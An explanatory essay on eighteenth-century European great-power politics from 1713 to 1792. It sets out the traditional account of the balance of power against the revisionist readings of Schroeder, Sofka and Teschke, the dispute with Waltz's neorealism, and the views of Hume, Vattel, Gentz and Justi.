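# The revisionist view of the eighteenth-century balance of power as predatory and unstable

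## The European states from 1713 to 1792 and what "stable" could mean

Historians use "the eighteenth-century balance of power" to describe relations among Europe's stronger states between the Treaty of Utrecht in 1713 and the outbreak of war with revolutionary France in 1792. These states competed for territory and trade, with no authority above them to settle their quarrels. On the traditional account, the balance preserved the independence of the main states and moderated their wars. On the revisionist account, balance politics was predatory and undermined its own stability, because it rewarded states for expanding and let them do so at the expense of weaker neighbours.

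The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what rulers were trying to do and, less obviously, about what it would mean to call such a system stable.

### The great powers and their neighbours

By 1763 five states counted as great powers: Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia. A great power here means a state that could fight any other and had a voice in every major settlement. France had a large population and a large army. Britain relied on its navy, overseas trade and ability to borrow. "Austria" is shorthand for all the lands of the Habsburg family, including Bohemia and Hungary. Prussia, a north German kingdom, was the smallest of the five but kept an army that was very large for its population. Russia had joined western European diplomacy most recently.

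The list would have looked different in 1713, when Spain, Sweden and the Dutch Republic still had some claim to be great powers. CCCOnline's *Balance of Power Shift in Europe*, a college history text, ties the rise of Russia and Prussia, and the decline of Sweden and Poland, to the Great Northern War, which ended in 1721. Prussia's place remained doubtful for another forty years, until the country survived the Seven Years' War intact.

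Weaker states lay between and around these powers. Poland was very large, but its nobles elected the king, and each election tempted the neighbours to push their own candidates. The Ottoman Empire ruled the Balkans and, through a dependent state in the Crimea, much of the northern shore of the Black Sea. Sweden no longer dominated the Baltic as it had in the previous century. Germany consisted of several hundred territories within the loose Holy Roman Empire. A few, such as Bavaria and Saxony, were big enough to run their own foreign policies. Italy was also divided, and foreign dynasties traded parts of it among themselves at one peace conference after another.

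### The main wars and treaties

- 1713–14: The treaties of Utrecht and Rastatt ended the War of the Spanish Succession. A grandson of Louis XIV of France kept the Spanish throne, on condition that the two crowns never unite. Austria took the Spanish Netherlands (roughly today's Belgium) and most of Spain's Italian lands.
- 1716–31: Britain and France, normally enemies, maintained an alliance.
- 1721: The Treaty of Nystad ended the Great Northern War. Russia took Sweden's provinces on the eastern Baltic.
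- 1733–38: In the War of the Polish Succession, Russia and Austria secured the Polish throne for their candidate against the French one. The peace moved Naples and Sicily from Austria to a Spanish prince and promised Lorraine to France.
- 1740–48: Frederick II of Prussia seized the rich Austrian province of Silesia, and the War of the Austrian Succession followed. The Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle reversed most conquests but left Silesia with Prussia.
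- 1756–63: Austria allied with its old enemy France. In the Seven Years' War, Britain and Prussia fought France, Austria and Russia. Britain took Canada from France, and Prussia kept Silesia.
- 1768–74: Russia defeated the Ottoman Empire and gained a foothold on the Black Sea.
- 1772: Russia, Prussia and Austria took about a third of Poland.
- 1778–79: Austria and Prussia fought a brief, almost bloodless war over the succession in Bavaria, which the Treaty of Teschen ended.
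- 1778–83: France fought Britain again, on the side of the American colonists.
- 1783: Russia annexed the Crimea.
- 1787–91: Russia, this time with Austrian help, fought the Ottomans once more and gained further territory.
- 1792: France declared war on Austria in April, and Prussia joined the Austrian side. War between France and a series of coalitions continued, with short breaks, until 1815.

Russia, Prussia and Austria removed what remained of Poland from the map in 1793 and 1795, just after the period closes.

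### Three meanings of "balance of power"

Writers have used the phrase "balance of power" for at least three things.

One is a distribution of strength in which, at a given date, no leading state outweighs the rest in armies, revenues and population. In principle, anyone with good figures could check this without knowing what any ruler intended.

The balance of power can also mean a policy of checking the strongest state, for example by joining the weaker side in a war or by giving up a gain that would alarm the others. Evidence of such a policy comes from letters, instructions to ambassadors and, above all, choices that required a government to sacrifice something.

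The phrase can also mean a system that regulates itself, in which any state that grows too strong provokes the others into resisting, so that strength drifts back towards rough equality without anyone directing it. To show that such a system existed, a historian would need to find this pattern repeating over decades and have some reason to think that the resistance produced it. Statesmen of the time already talked in these terms. The international relations scholar Michael Sheehan notes that they called the order created by the peace treaties of 1713–14 "the system of Utrecht".

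The meanings are easily confused. Campbell and Burns explain in *Balance of Power* that the phrase "balance of power" both describes a condition towards which international life supposedly tends and recommends that condition to right-thinking statesmen. The two uses support each other. If a balance will come about anyway, it is sensible to work for it, and that work makes it come about more readily. Campbell and Burns then ask whether a balance can exist when people are unaware of any need to maintain it.

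A balance of power can exist without any state seeking it, if "balance" means only a distribution of strength. Five states might each want to dominate the others but run out of money first, leaving them roughly equal. Sofka (2001), in *The eighteenth century international system*, thinks something like this happened. He finds a rough balance of measurable forces in the mid-1730s, the early 1750s and the mid-1780s, but holds that the great powers were pursuing primacy, a position of superiority over their rivals, and had little interest in parity. The evidence on motives comes later, but his position is coherent, so equal strength at some date doesn't prove that states were following a balancing policy, and we can't infer equal strength from a minister's praise for the balance.

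### Compensation and partition

Compensation is the claim that when one power gains territory, its rivals are owed gains of similar worth. In an invented example, three strong states, A, B and C, have 100 units of strength each, and a weak neighbour, D, has 40. A takes ten units from D. B and C object that A is now ahead, and each claims and receives ten units from D as well.

| | A | B | C | D |
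|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| A takes ten | 110 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| B and C take ten each | 110 | 110 | 110 | 10 |

The three strong states are as evenly matched at the end as they were at the beginning. D has lost three-quarters of its strength, although it attacked nobody.

B and C could also have restored equality by making A hand back the ten units. That would have left D whole, but it might have meant a war with A, whereas taking ten units each from D was easy. Compensation is therefore only one way to restore equality, and it appeals because the loss falls on a state too weak to refuse.

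How long compensation can keep the peace depends on how many states are in D's position. If A takes D's last ten units, B and C will again want ten each, but D will have nothing left to give. B and C must then find another weak neighbour, take the difference from A, or accept that they have fallen behind.

Real provinces were not interchangeable units. One might have more taxpayers and another a better fortress or a river mouth, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether their shares were equal. Each also had an interest in judging its own share too small.

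Partition is the agreed division of another state's territory among several powers. In the example, D's losses amount to a partition if A, B and C agree on the shares. Partition overlaps with compensation, but powers can compensate one another with lands in different places, and they can plan a partition when there is no earlier gain to offset. The victim can also be a strong state. The historian Paul Schroeder, the leading figure among the revisionists, observes in *The 19th-Century International System* (1986) that plans to carve up great powers were a normal, built-in part of eighteenth-century politics. Austria was the intended victim in 1740 and Prussia in 1756.

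Compensation is nevertheless an accepted part of balance-of-power theory. Schroeder (1975), in *The "Balance of Power" System*, lists it among the ways states can reach an equilibrium, alongside postwar settlements and other peaceful territorial arrangements. In this account, the equilibrium is meant to prevent violent conflict and to protect the independence and security of individual states. In the invented example, A, B and C prevent violent conflict, but D loses most of its independence and security.

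### Four tests of stability

Whether a system counts as stable depends on what it must preserve. Four possibilities matter for the eighteenth century.

The most obvious meaning of stability is peace. Schroeder cites a count of 1,858,000 battlefield deaths in European wars between 1715 and 1792, or roughly 24,000 a year. He warns against relying heavily on such figures because the records are poor. The deaths were also spread unevenly. He describes a fairly calm period up to 1740, an upheaval until 1763 and a calmer period after that. Peace can be measured by how often wars occur or by how destructive they are. Sofka calls the wars after 1713 incessant, but inconclusive and relatively brief, which is a bad record on frequency and a somewhat better one on severity.

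Not everyone agrees that the balance of power was meant to keep the peace. Campbell and Burns report that some of its defenders have claimed it does so, or at least limits wars. The British politician and writer Edmund Burke thought it had caused a great many fruitless wars. For critics of this kind, the balance could be expected to protect liberty rather than peace.

Stability could also mean that the great powers survive. All five great powers of 1763 still existed in 1792, so the system passes that test. It does much less well on a stricter test, which is whether those powers were secure. Sofka argues that Austria's aim in the Seven Years' War was to dismember Prussia, not merely to recover Silesia. Prussia survived, but escaping destruction in one war did not guarantee that it would escape in the next.

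Stability could also mean that small states were secure. An article in the 1860 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica described the ultimate intention of the balance as securing every state in the enjoyment of all its rights, by giving its neighbours an interest in its safety. Poland's situation after 1772 plainly fell below that high standard. Most of the German and Italian states still existed in 1792, so a historian who looks only at Poland will reach a harsher verdict than one who counts every principality. The verdict also depends on whether states had only to survive or also to remain independent, since foreign powers had twice chosen Poland's king before it lost any land in 1772.

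The last test is the absence of a dominant state. Hegemony means one power's leadership or domination of a whole system of states or of a region. No state achieved it over Europe as a whole between 1713 and 1792, but Britain was far ahead overseas after 1763, and Russia dominated Poland for much of the century. The test concerns only single states, so a system can pass it even when a group of powers can together do what they like to everyone else, as A, B and C can to D.

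A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a single ruler conquered the whole continent, wars between states might stop, but the system would fail the test of dominance. A long coalition war to prevent such a conquest would produce the opposite result. The division of Poland in 1772 helped to avert a war between Russia and its German neighbours and left all the great powers standing, but it took territory from Poland, which was not a great power. The Seven Years' War broke the peace, although every great power survived and none came to dominate the continent.

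The results can also change with the dates chosen. In the invented example, the strong states do well on every test that concerns them, but only until D has nothing left to give. A historian whose study ended in 1735 would see a calmer Europe than one whose study ended in 1763. So any claim that the eighteenth-century system was stable or unstable has to be checked against each of the four tests separately, for stated years. Most of the support for the traditional account comes from the survival of the great powers and the fact that no single state dominated Europe. Revisionists point to the fate of Poland and to how often the great powers came under threat.

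## How historians have read the system

### The traditional account

In 1907 the English historian Arthur Hassall published *The Balance of Power*, a survey of European politics between 1715 and 1789. Few scholars disputed that description of the period for most of the following century. As late as 1993 the diplomatic historian M. S. Anderson wrote that the eighteenth century had accepted the balance as a guide to the conduct of states more generally than any other period, though he added that the idea also met very hostile criticism at the time. Sofka complains that writers on international relations had come to assume reflexively that the balance of power characterized the period.

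*Europe's Classical Balance of Power* (1955), by the American historian Edward Gulick, gives the fullest account of what such a balance was supposed to do. Gulick pieced the theory together from the writings of statesmen and political authors, then used it to interpret the coalition that defeated Napoleon and the peace of 1814–15. The theory assumes a group of independent states close enough to affect one another, whose governments can estimate each other's strength. It also assumes that no state is already too strong for the rest to resist. Its main aim is to preserve these states' independence by preventing any one of them from becoming dominant. Peace matters less, so a government that follows the theory must sometimes go to war before a rival grows too strong to stop.

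Gulick also described how governments maintain the balance. They watch their neighbours' strength, make alliances and intervene abroad when a change threatens the balance. A state such as Britain can "hold the balance" by staying uncommitted and then joining the weaker side. Since an enemy in one war may be a useful ally in the next, governments should stay free to change partners and should not destroy a defeated state. Governments form a general coalition only as a last resort.

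Gulick lists reciprocal compensation among these techniques, so the revisionists could find it in the traditional account. But compensation fits badly with the main aim, because it can leave a weaker state, like D in the invented example, too small to survive.

The German historian Ludwig Dehio took a longer view in *The Precarious Balance*, published in German in 1948. He described a series of bids to dominate Europe by the Habsburgs Charles V and Philip II, Louis XIV, Napoleon and finally Germany. A coalition defeated each one. The decisive weight usually came from states at the edge of Europe or beyond it, such as Britain with its overseas trade, Russia with its huge territory and later the United States. In Dehio's account, the balance kept working because new powers kept entering it, not because it was a closed mechanism that corrected itself. Eventually the newcomers overshadowed Europe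 altogether.

Dehio's pattern supports the traditional account only indirectly for the years 1713 to 1792. Louis XIV's bid to dominate the continent was over by then and Napoleon's had not begun, so the period contains no example of a coalition defeating such a bid. Gulick's long worked example, the war against Napoleon, also falls outside it. Nobody came close to dominating Europe during these years. The traditional explanation is that the prospect of a hostile coalition deterred anyone from trying, but there could be other reasons why nobody tried or succeeded.

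Political scientists liked the period instead as a test case for balance-of-power theory. Michael Doyle, in *Ways of War and Peace* (1997), called eighteenth-century Europe "as perfect a laboratory of classical balance of power politics" as history was likely to provide. It had several powers of comparable weight, no government above them, and few fixed loyalties of religion or ideology to stop them from changing sides. If balancing did not happen under these conditions, it would be hard to expect it anywhere.

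Sofka reconstructs the reasoning these authors share, which holds that rival powers deterred large conquests and that statesmen had learned to limit their own demands. Their evidence is that ministers constantly praised the balance and that no conspicuous war for mastery of Europe took place. Supporters also point to the treaties of Aix-la-Chapelle and Teschen, which mostly kept or restored existing borders.

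Moderate results are weak evidence of moderate intentions, since a greedy plan that fails can also leave the map much as it was. The French historian Albert Sorel wrote a history of the Eastern Question and the first partition of Poland in 1878, and in 1885 began a large work on Europe and the French Revolution. He already portrayed the diplomacy of the old monarchies as greedy and indifferent to law, and argued that the revolutionaries took over its aims and methods. The modern revisionists share his low opinion of old-regime diplomacy but disagree about what drove it.

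### Schroeder's argument about the rules

In *The Transformation of European Politics, 1763–1848* (1994), his main work on the period, Schroeder argues that eighteenth-century statesmen did follow the rules of balance-of-power politics, and that following them made the system predatory and unstable.

The rules were customs that all statesmen understood. A ruler could claim compensation when a rival gained, and an indemnity in land or money for the effort of fighting. Rulers used alliances to gain strength and to control their partners. The interest of the state came before ordinary moral obligations, and a ruler had to defend his honour and rank. Governments also accepted that no single state should dominate Europe, but this was one rule among several and did not forbid expansion.

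Revisionists argue that because no authority protects anyone, each ruler's safety depends on his strength compared with his neighbours'. Under the custom of compensation, any change on the map gives every other ruler a reason to claim something, and those who don't claim fall behind those who do. On this view, even a cautious government has to look for gains.

Equal gains do not make rival states safe. If Austria and Prussia both grow by a tenth, each still faces a neighbour that can attack it, now with a slightly larger army. It is safer to reduce the neighbour to a lower rank, so that it can never be a threat again. Rulers could see when a rival planned to do this to them, which gave them a motive to attack early. Frederick II invaded Saxony in 1756 while Austria was still assembling the coalition that was meant to break up Prussia. In Schroeder's account, nobody had to cheat or be unusually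 wicked for this to happen. He writes that the politics of central and eastern Europe "conformed to all the eighteenth century balance of power assumptions", a claim that Sofka quotes in order to reject it.

The custom that each power must match the others' gains explains why even reluctant governments took part, which a theory of simple greed does not. The Austrian chancellor Kaunitz joined the partition of Poland in 1772 uneasily, and mainly to avoid a war. Such a custom would push a government in his position to join.

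The argument that states followed rules can become circular. Nobody enacted these rules, so historians have to infer them from what states did, and it is then too easy to use the rules to explain the same actions. To avoid this, historians need evidence that ministers appealed to a rule when it was inconvenient to them, or accepted a rival's claim because they thought it was justified and not only because the rival had a large army nearby.

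### Sofka's argument about primacy

Sofka thinks the great powers sought primacy, and he denies that balance thinking guided their policy at all. He therefore disagrees with both Schroeder and Gulick, and he names Schroeder among the writers who have treated the late eighteenth century as a model balance system with clear rules.

He says that a working balance system needs two things. The main states must accept some existing settlement as legitimate, and their rulers must hold back from demands that would overturn it. Sofka finds neither. The usual candidate for an accepted settlement is the peace of Utrecht, but every great power tried to alter the map at some point after 1713:

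- Britain in America, India and the Caribbean after 1739
- France in America and central Europe in the 1750s, and again after 1770
- Austria against France in 1725, and in Germany after 1748
- Prussia in Silesia in 1740 and over Bavaria in 1778
- Russia in Poland and the Balkans after 1768

Some of the plans involved taking much more than a border province. In 1725 Austria and Spain considered annexing parts of France, and Catherine II of Russia considered gutting the Ottoman Empire, Poland and Sweden at various times.

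Sofka makes his most detailed case from the overseas rivalry between Britain and France. Ministers in both countries believed in mercantilism, the doctrine that the world's wealth and trade are more or less fixed. On this view, one country's gain is another's loss, and an equal division leaves both exposed. A British merchant wrote that his country's trade would improve only by the "total extinction" of the French. In 1716 Vaudreuil, the governor of French Canada, predicted that in a new war the English would try to seize Canada and with it all of North America, and that Spain might then lose Mexico. William Shirley, the governor of Massachusetts, wrote in 1749 that the dispute then beginning would decide the mastery of the continent.

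Sofka calls the treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle a breathing space. He reports that opinion of it in London and Paris was scathing, that Parisians began to say "stupid as the peace", and that skirmishes broke out in the Ohio Valley and the Caribbean almost at once. The Anglo-French alliance of 1716 to 1731 doesn't fit a story of constant rivalry, but he attributes it to domestic trouble. Britain had a new dynasty and France a child king with an uncertain succession, and both governments needed peace abroad until they were more secure at home.

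On this reading the French Revolution changed much less than most textbooks suggest. Sofka sees little difference between the aims of the British minister William Pitt in America from 1757 to 1760 and those of Napoleon in Europe from 1805 to 1807. Revolutionary France could raise men and money on a scale that Louis XV could not, and earlier governments had held back more from a lack of means than from respect for the balance. Much of this argument resembles Sorel's.

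There is strong evidence that all five powers wanted more than they had. It is harder to establish that they wanted primacy, because a state can want a province without wanting to be supreme. Prussia became a great power by taking Silesia but was still the smallest of the five. Some of Sofka's own evidence also reads like balance thinking. Vaudreuil ends his letter by warning how formidable England would become in Europe if it took the rest of North America, and balancing policies start from this fear of another state's preponderance. In 1773 the French foreign minister d'Aiguillon proposed an alliance with Britain to stop Russia from pushing further into eastern Europe and the Balkans. George III welcomed the idea, but his ministers turned it down. France's failed attempt to balance against Russia is better evidence that balancing seldom succeeded than that nobody seriously attempted it.

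### Teschke's argument about dynasties and land

Benno Teschke, an international relations scholar who works in the Marxist tradition, looked for the cause in how rulers got their income. His article *Theorizing the Westphalian System of States* (2002) starts from the economy of the continental monarchies, which drew most of their revenue, directly or indirectly, from peasants. Kings and nobles had little prospect of raising output by investing in better farming, so rulers who wanted a larger income had to either take more from their existing peasants or acquire land with more peasants on it.

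Land also belonged, in a sense, to the ruling family. A king could inherit a province, gain one by marriage, or swap it for another, much as a landowner could with an estate. This helps explain why so many wars of the period were called wars of succession, and why the powers could reassign Naples, Sicily and Lorraine in the peace of 1738 without consulting the inhabitants.

Teschke argues that continental rulers considered a settlement balanced when they all gained in proportion. The process that kept strong states equal therefore also eliminated weak ones. Gulick treats the loss of an independent state as a failure of the balance, whereas Teschke sees it as the normal way these rulers kept level with each other.

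Teschke makes an exception of Britain. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled the country's finances, and capitalist farming gave the state a growing income without new land in Europe. British governments therefore didn't need to take territory on the continent, and could pay whichever allies would stop France from dominating it. Teschke argues that deliberate balancing did exist, but that only Britain had an economy that made it a sensible policy.

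Teschke's account explains why rulers thought provinces were exchangeable better than it explains change over time. Jeremy Black (1998), in a review of Heinz Duchhardt's *Balance of Power und Pentarchie*, describes a shift during the century from an overwhelming concern with dynasties towards the interests of states. Prussia's legal claim to Silesia was already weak in 1740, and the shares of Poland that the partitioning powers took in 1772 had little basis in inheritance. Teschke can reply that rulers still needed taxable land after they stopped using family claims to justify taking it. This reply supports the economic half of his theory but somewhat weakens the dynastic half.

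### Where the revisionists contradict each other

The three accounts agree that continental politics was predatory but explain it differently, as their readings of Austria's war against Prussia in 1756 show. In Schroeder's view, Austria behaved as the rules encouraged it to, because it had lost a rich province to a rival that remained dangerous, and the recognised remedy was to break that rival up. Sofka thinks Austria wanted mastery in Germany and that its talk of balance did not guide its actions. Teschke would point to the lost taxpayers, whom the dynasty could replace only by conquest.

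Historians disagree about the role of the balance. Schroeder considers it a cause of the wars. Sofka denies that it caused anything. He finds rough equality at certain dates, but regards it as an accident that left everyone dissatisfied. Teschke thinks an equilibrium existed and that rulers pursued it, but he argues that it consisted of matching one another's gains, and he attributes the disappearance of weak states to this.

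These positions imply different evidence. If equality was an accident, it should have varied with military success, and governments should have stopped talking about equal shares whenever they could take more. If rulers aimed at matched growth, their negotiators should have spent time measuring shares and sometimes accepted an equal share when they could have had a larger one. The way governments divided territory is therefore a better test than their praise of equilibrium.

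Teschke and Sofka also disagree about Britain, though less than it seems. Sofka counts Britain among the seekers of primacy because of its conduct overseas. In Europe, he says, its aim was negative, to stop France from allying with a third power and distracting London from trade. A British government could pay allies to keep France busy in Europe, which fits Teschke's picture of a balancing Britain, while defeating France in Canada.

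Schroeder, Sofka and Teschke would also disagree about how the system could have been made less predatory. For Schroeder, statesmen would have had to adopt different rules, which he believes they did by 1815. Sofka ties the drive for primacy to assumptions such as a fixed stock of trade, and contrasts it with the outlook of later statesmen such as Metternich and Bismarck. On his account, rulers would first have had to be content with what they held. On Teschke's account, neither change would have lasted long while continental states still depended on land for their income.

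### The dispute with Waltz and the neorealists

*Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory*, an article Schroeder published in the same year as his book, seems at first to contradict the book. He says in the book that states followed balance-of-power rules, but in the article that they seldom balanced.

Its target was Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded the school called neorealism. Waltz set out to explain international politics by its structure, above all by anarchy, which in this literature means only that no government stands over the states. Each state must look after its own survival, which is at risk if another state becomes overwhelmingly strong. States therefore tend to resist the strongest by arming or making alliances, so balances of power should keep forming whether or not anyone wants one. Waltz's theory thus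 gives a reason for the self-regulating system in the list of three meanings.

Schroeder found that, over three centuries of European history, threatened states usually did something other than balance against the stronger side. Some hid, by declaring neutrality or keeping out of the way. Others joined the stronger side, which political scientists call bandwagoning. After Peter the Great beat the Swedish army early in the eighteenth century, for example, smaller powers joined Russia mainly to get a share of Sweden's empire. Still others tried what Schroeder called "transcending", which meant rising above the contest through law, institutions or agreement. During a crisis in the Holy Roman Empire in 1785, some of the smallest German states appealed to law and tried to form their own union because they could not stop Austria or Prussia by force. Schroeder also rejected Waltz's view that all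 states perform the same functions, because he found that some specialised as buffers, neutrals or holders of the balance.

The article and the book seem to contradict each other only because they use "balance" in different senses. The book's balance-of-power rules are customs about compensation, indemnities and rank, while balancing in the article means opposing the stronger side. A government that joins a powerful neighbour in return for part of a third country follows the custom of compensation but does not balance in the article's sense. Prussia did this in 1771, when Frederick II proposed to Catherine II that they divide Polish territory.

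In *History vs. Neo-realism* (1995), an exchange of letters with Schroeder, the political scientists Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman accepted that he had produced evidence for his main finding, that states in general do not balance. They agreed that this contradicts one of Waltz's predictions and that Waltz's supporters should reconsider their model, but denied that it damaged neorealism as a whole.

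The Elmans' main complaint was that Schroeder had treated one theory as an entire school. Neorealists share some assumptions, for instance that states act in anarchy, look after themselves and respond fairly rationally to outside dangers and opportunities, but those assumptions allow several predictions. Robert Gilpin, whom the Elmans count as a neorealist, expects long periods in which one state dominates and the others think resistance hopeless. Evidence of Russian domination in the east or British supremacy at sea would not count against his theory. The Elmans also rejected the claim that a state abandons self-help when it hides or bandwagons. The small German states of 1785 chose the policy that seemed most likely to protect them, given how weak they were.

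The Elmans added that Waltz himself expects balancing to fail some of the time. With several great powers, each may leave the burden of resistance to another, which is called buck-passing. Domestic politics may also interfere. The Elmans also thought that a theory should stay in use until someone has a better one, so they suggested repairing Waltz's. One repair would drop his assumption that states care more about keeping what they have than about getting what they covet, so that the theory would cover bandwagoning for profit as well as balancing. The repaired theory would come close to Sofka's picture of the five great powers, which suggests that a neorealist could accept most of Sofka's history.

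Schroeder's answer was short and bad-tempered. He said that the Elmans had made neorealism safe from historical evidence by making it empty. He argued that the terms "state" and "state system" already imply that states exist in anarchy, look after themselves and avoid destruction. No historian could find a state that preferred loss to gain, so a theory resting on such statements predicts nothing in particular. He had attacked Waltz because Waltz said something definite that could be false. He called neorealism as the Elmans presented it "not even wrong", a phrase he took from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, and said he would not discuss the subject further, at least in that journal.

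Schroeder has the stronger argument about balancing. If a state confirms the theory whether it resists, hides or joins the aggressor, the theory does not help predict what Prussia or Saxony would do next. But he went too far in calling every alternative the Elmans offered empty. They had said that evidence of domestic politics generally outweighing foreign pressure would count against neorealism, and by their reading Schroeder himself had supplied one such case, England's entry into the Nine Years' War of 1688–97. Historians can check whether there are many more, so at least that part of the neorealist position is open to evidence.

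Waltz gave a more basic answer about the purpose of theory in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, an essay first published in 1988. He wrote that theory deals in regularities and cannot account for accidents or unexpected events. In reality everything is connected, but a theory isolates one domain, picks out a few factors as more important than the rest and states how they are related, so pointing to things it leaves out is no objection. The Elmans also inferred that the motives Waltz gives to states are assumptions made for the sake of prediction, much as economists assume that firms maximise profits, so a historian who shows that ministers had other motives has not refuted him.

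Waltz's theory is about regularities, so it can withstand many of historians' criticisms, including the complaint that it cannot explain why a particular minister chose a particular ally. But it remains open to Schroeder's central charge that the regularity it depends on was mostly absent over three centuries.

Waltz also held that anarchy breeds war, because no one can prevent states from using force and each must prepare for the possibility that another will. That could be true even if no state ever joined the weaker side. A Europe of governments that hid from threats, joined the stronger side and carved up their neighbours would still be warlike. Schroeder's own account of the eighteenth century describes something like this, and the more predatory he makes the period look, the better it seems to illustrate Waltz's claim that anarchy breeds war.

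*Not even for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries*, Schroeder's chapter in *History and Neorealism* (2010), begins with a remark attributed to the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, that Waltz's theory was a good one for the seventeenth century. Schroeder granted that it appears to fit the years 1648 to 1789 especially well, with their almost constant crises and wars, amoral power politics and shifting alliances. But he argued that anarchy also drives states to seek order. A ruler without protection has reasons to arm, but he also has reasons to want reliable treaties, recognised rights and predictable neighbours. The small German states that appealed to law in 1785 were responding to anarchy as much as Frederick II was when he seized Silesia.

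If this is right, anarchy alone cannot explain how warlike a period is. Europe lacked a common government both in the fairly calm decades before 1740 and in the upheaval that followed. A neorealist can reasonably answer that anarchy makes war possible and that particular wars have particular causes, but historians would still have to explain most of the difference between a calm decade and a violent one.

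### Schroeder's reputation now

Reviewers have admired Schroeder's work without always accepting his account of the eighteenth century. Black ranked *The Transformation of European Politics* with Duchhardt's history of the years 1700 to 1785 as a major recent work, and called Schroeder an acknowledged master of the early nineteenth century. He found the treatment of the late eighteenth century thinner, and suspected that Schroeder had made the period look worse so that the later order would look better. He also thought the book too centred on Europe. Schroeder considered the wider world mainly where European powers fought over it, but in Black's opinion China's struggle with the Dzungars of Central Asia, from the 1690s to the 1750s, mattered far more than much of what occupied the European courts.

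Criticism of neorealism has not brought history and international relations together. The Times Higher Education reviewer of *History and Neorealism* doubted that the collection would encourage historians to explore international relations theory, but hoped it would make neorealists more aware of the "sterility" of their direction.

Schroeder died in 2020. In February 2025 Verso published two volumes of his essays, *America's Fatal Leap* and *Stealing Horses to Great Applause*, with introductions by the Marxist historian Perry Anderson. Verso was an unexpected publisher for Schroeder, a conservative who had first published many of the pieces in *America's Fatal Leap* in the magazine *American Conservative*. Mathias Fuelling, reviewing the books for the socialist magazine Jacobin in April 2025 in *The Conservative Historian Every Socialist Should Read*, praised Schroeder for insights that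 could correct misconceptions on both the right and the left. In the Financial Times, Nicholas Mulder called him the one American historian who had risen to the challenge of explaining how the world had become so vulnerable to breakdown by 1914.

This praise is for Schroeder's work on the First World War and American foreign policy, and it does not show that specialists now accept his account of the years before 1792. Schroeder himself did connect the two periods, however. In the long, previously unpublished paper that ends *Stealing Horses to Great Applause*, he rethinks the First World War as "the last 18th-century war".

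## What treaties, writers and rulers said about the balance

Eighteenth-century governments talked about the balance of power constantly, and they wrote it into treaties from the start of the period. Schvéd (2021), in *The First Partition of Poland and the Issue of the European Balance*, identifies the Utrecht treaties as the first to name the European balance explicitly. When Britain and Spain made peace in July 1713, they described a just balance of power as the best and most solid foundation of lasting friendship and concord.

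These words came with a specific obligation. Philip V of Spain renounced his claim to the French throne, and the French princes who might have inherited Spain renounced theirs. Philip still hoped to succeed in France in the 1720s, so he had given up something he wanted. But the clause dealt only with the danger that the two crowns would be united. It did not limit how strong any other state might grow or give anyone a claim to land when a rival gained.

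Later treaties mentioned the balance as a courtesy. Sofka finds "obliging references" to it in virtually every important treaty after 1713, and he finds similar language in the papers of ministers such as Kaunitz in Austria, Vergennes in France and Panin in Russia. He quotes M. S. Anderson's remark that people often invoked the balance simply "to inhibit thought".

### What its defenders argued

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), treated the balance as common sense. He thought the ancient Greeks had practised it, whatever they called it. Athens supported Thebes against Sparta until the Thebans won at Leuctra, then sided with Sparta. Rome conquered its neighbours one after another because they never combined. King Massinissa of Numidia, for example, helped the Romans when an agreement with Carthage would have kept Rome out of Africa. Hume believed that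 the enormous monarchies that result from such failures ruin even the conqueror. Nobles prefer the court to a garrison on a distant frontier, so the ruler has to hire foreign troops, who eventually turn against him.

Hume conceded that the maxim of preserving the balance of power had little more authority among rulers in his own day than in antiquity, however widely theorists accepted it. He also thought that British governments began their wars against France with good reason and then refused to stop. In 1743 they could have offered the terms that they gladly accepted at Aix-la-Chapelle five years later. Hume blamed British vehemence, more than French ambition, for over half of these wars and for the whole public debt. Britain's allies made matters worse, because they counted on its help and rejected reasonable settlements. Hume's complaint was that a sincere policy of checking the strongest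 state can prolong wars. He was not accusing Britain of predation, so he was not an early revisionist.

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel asked when such a policy was lawful. In book 3 of *The Law of Nations* (1758) he described Europe as a kind of republic, whose independent members unite to maintain order and liberty. He defined the political balance as an arrangement in which no single power can predominate absolutely and "prescribe laws to the others". It does not require equal strength. He argued that nobody could make states equal without injustice and violence, and that trade, industry and inheritance would soon make them unequal again. He thought the weaker states should instead form confederacies against the strongest. They could also favour one another in trade and refuse the same advantages to the state they feared.

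War was harder to justify. Vattel held that a neighbour's growing power is never in itself a reason to attack, because a state that grows through good government or lawful inheritance injures nobody. The neighbour must also show signs that it means harm. Since certainty may come too late, a government may act on a reasonable presumption, as a man in a forest may when he sees a stranger level a musket at him. The right to act depends on the probability of the danger multiplied by its size, so a moderate chance of conquest can justify more than the near certainty of a small loss.

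Vattel's argument for acting before an attack leaves each government to judge for itself how likely and how serious a threat is. Frederick II could claim to face such a threat when he invaded Saxony in 1756, and Vattel, who served Saxony's ruler, had reason to know how the argument could be used. He admitted that fear had misled governments before, and wrote that the powers that fought to keep a French prince off the Spanish throne had turned out to be too suspicious. He was himself too trusting of England, which he praised for holding the balance and thought "cured of the rage for conquest" in the year before British troops took Quebec. *Vattel, the Balance of Power, and the Moral Justification of War* notes that the balance hardly figures in his great work as a whole.

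In 1806, when Napoleon already dominated much of the continent, Friedrich Gentz, a Prussian-born publicist who later advised Metternich, defined the balance more demandingly than Vattel had. *Friedenserklärung. Gleichgewicht und Konsens in den internationalen Beziehungen in Europa um 1815* (Kronenbitter, 2009) quotes his definition in German. In a balance, no state can damage the independence or essential rights of another without meeting effective resistance from somewhere and so endangering itself. Gentz preferred to speak of counterweights, because he expected the balance to sway constantly within limits and never reach perfect equilibrium. He included the smallest states, arguing that one small enough to fit within a single city wall should be as sacred to its neighbours as one whose power stretched over lands and seas.

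### Justi and Kant

Johann Heinrich Gottlob von Justi, a German writer on government, called the European balance a chimera in the title of a 1758 book. He argued that a state's strength depends largely on how well its rulers govern it. Neighbours who counted only territory would therefore misjudge that strength, while a right to act against any increase in it would let them punish a king for improving his farms and finances. Justi also denied that states fought for the balance, and challenged his readers to name one that had gone to war for it without some particular interest of its own.

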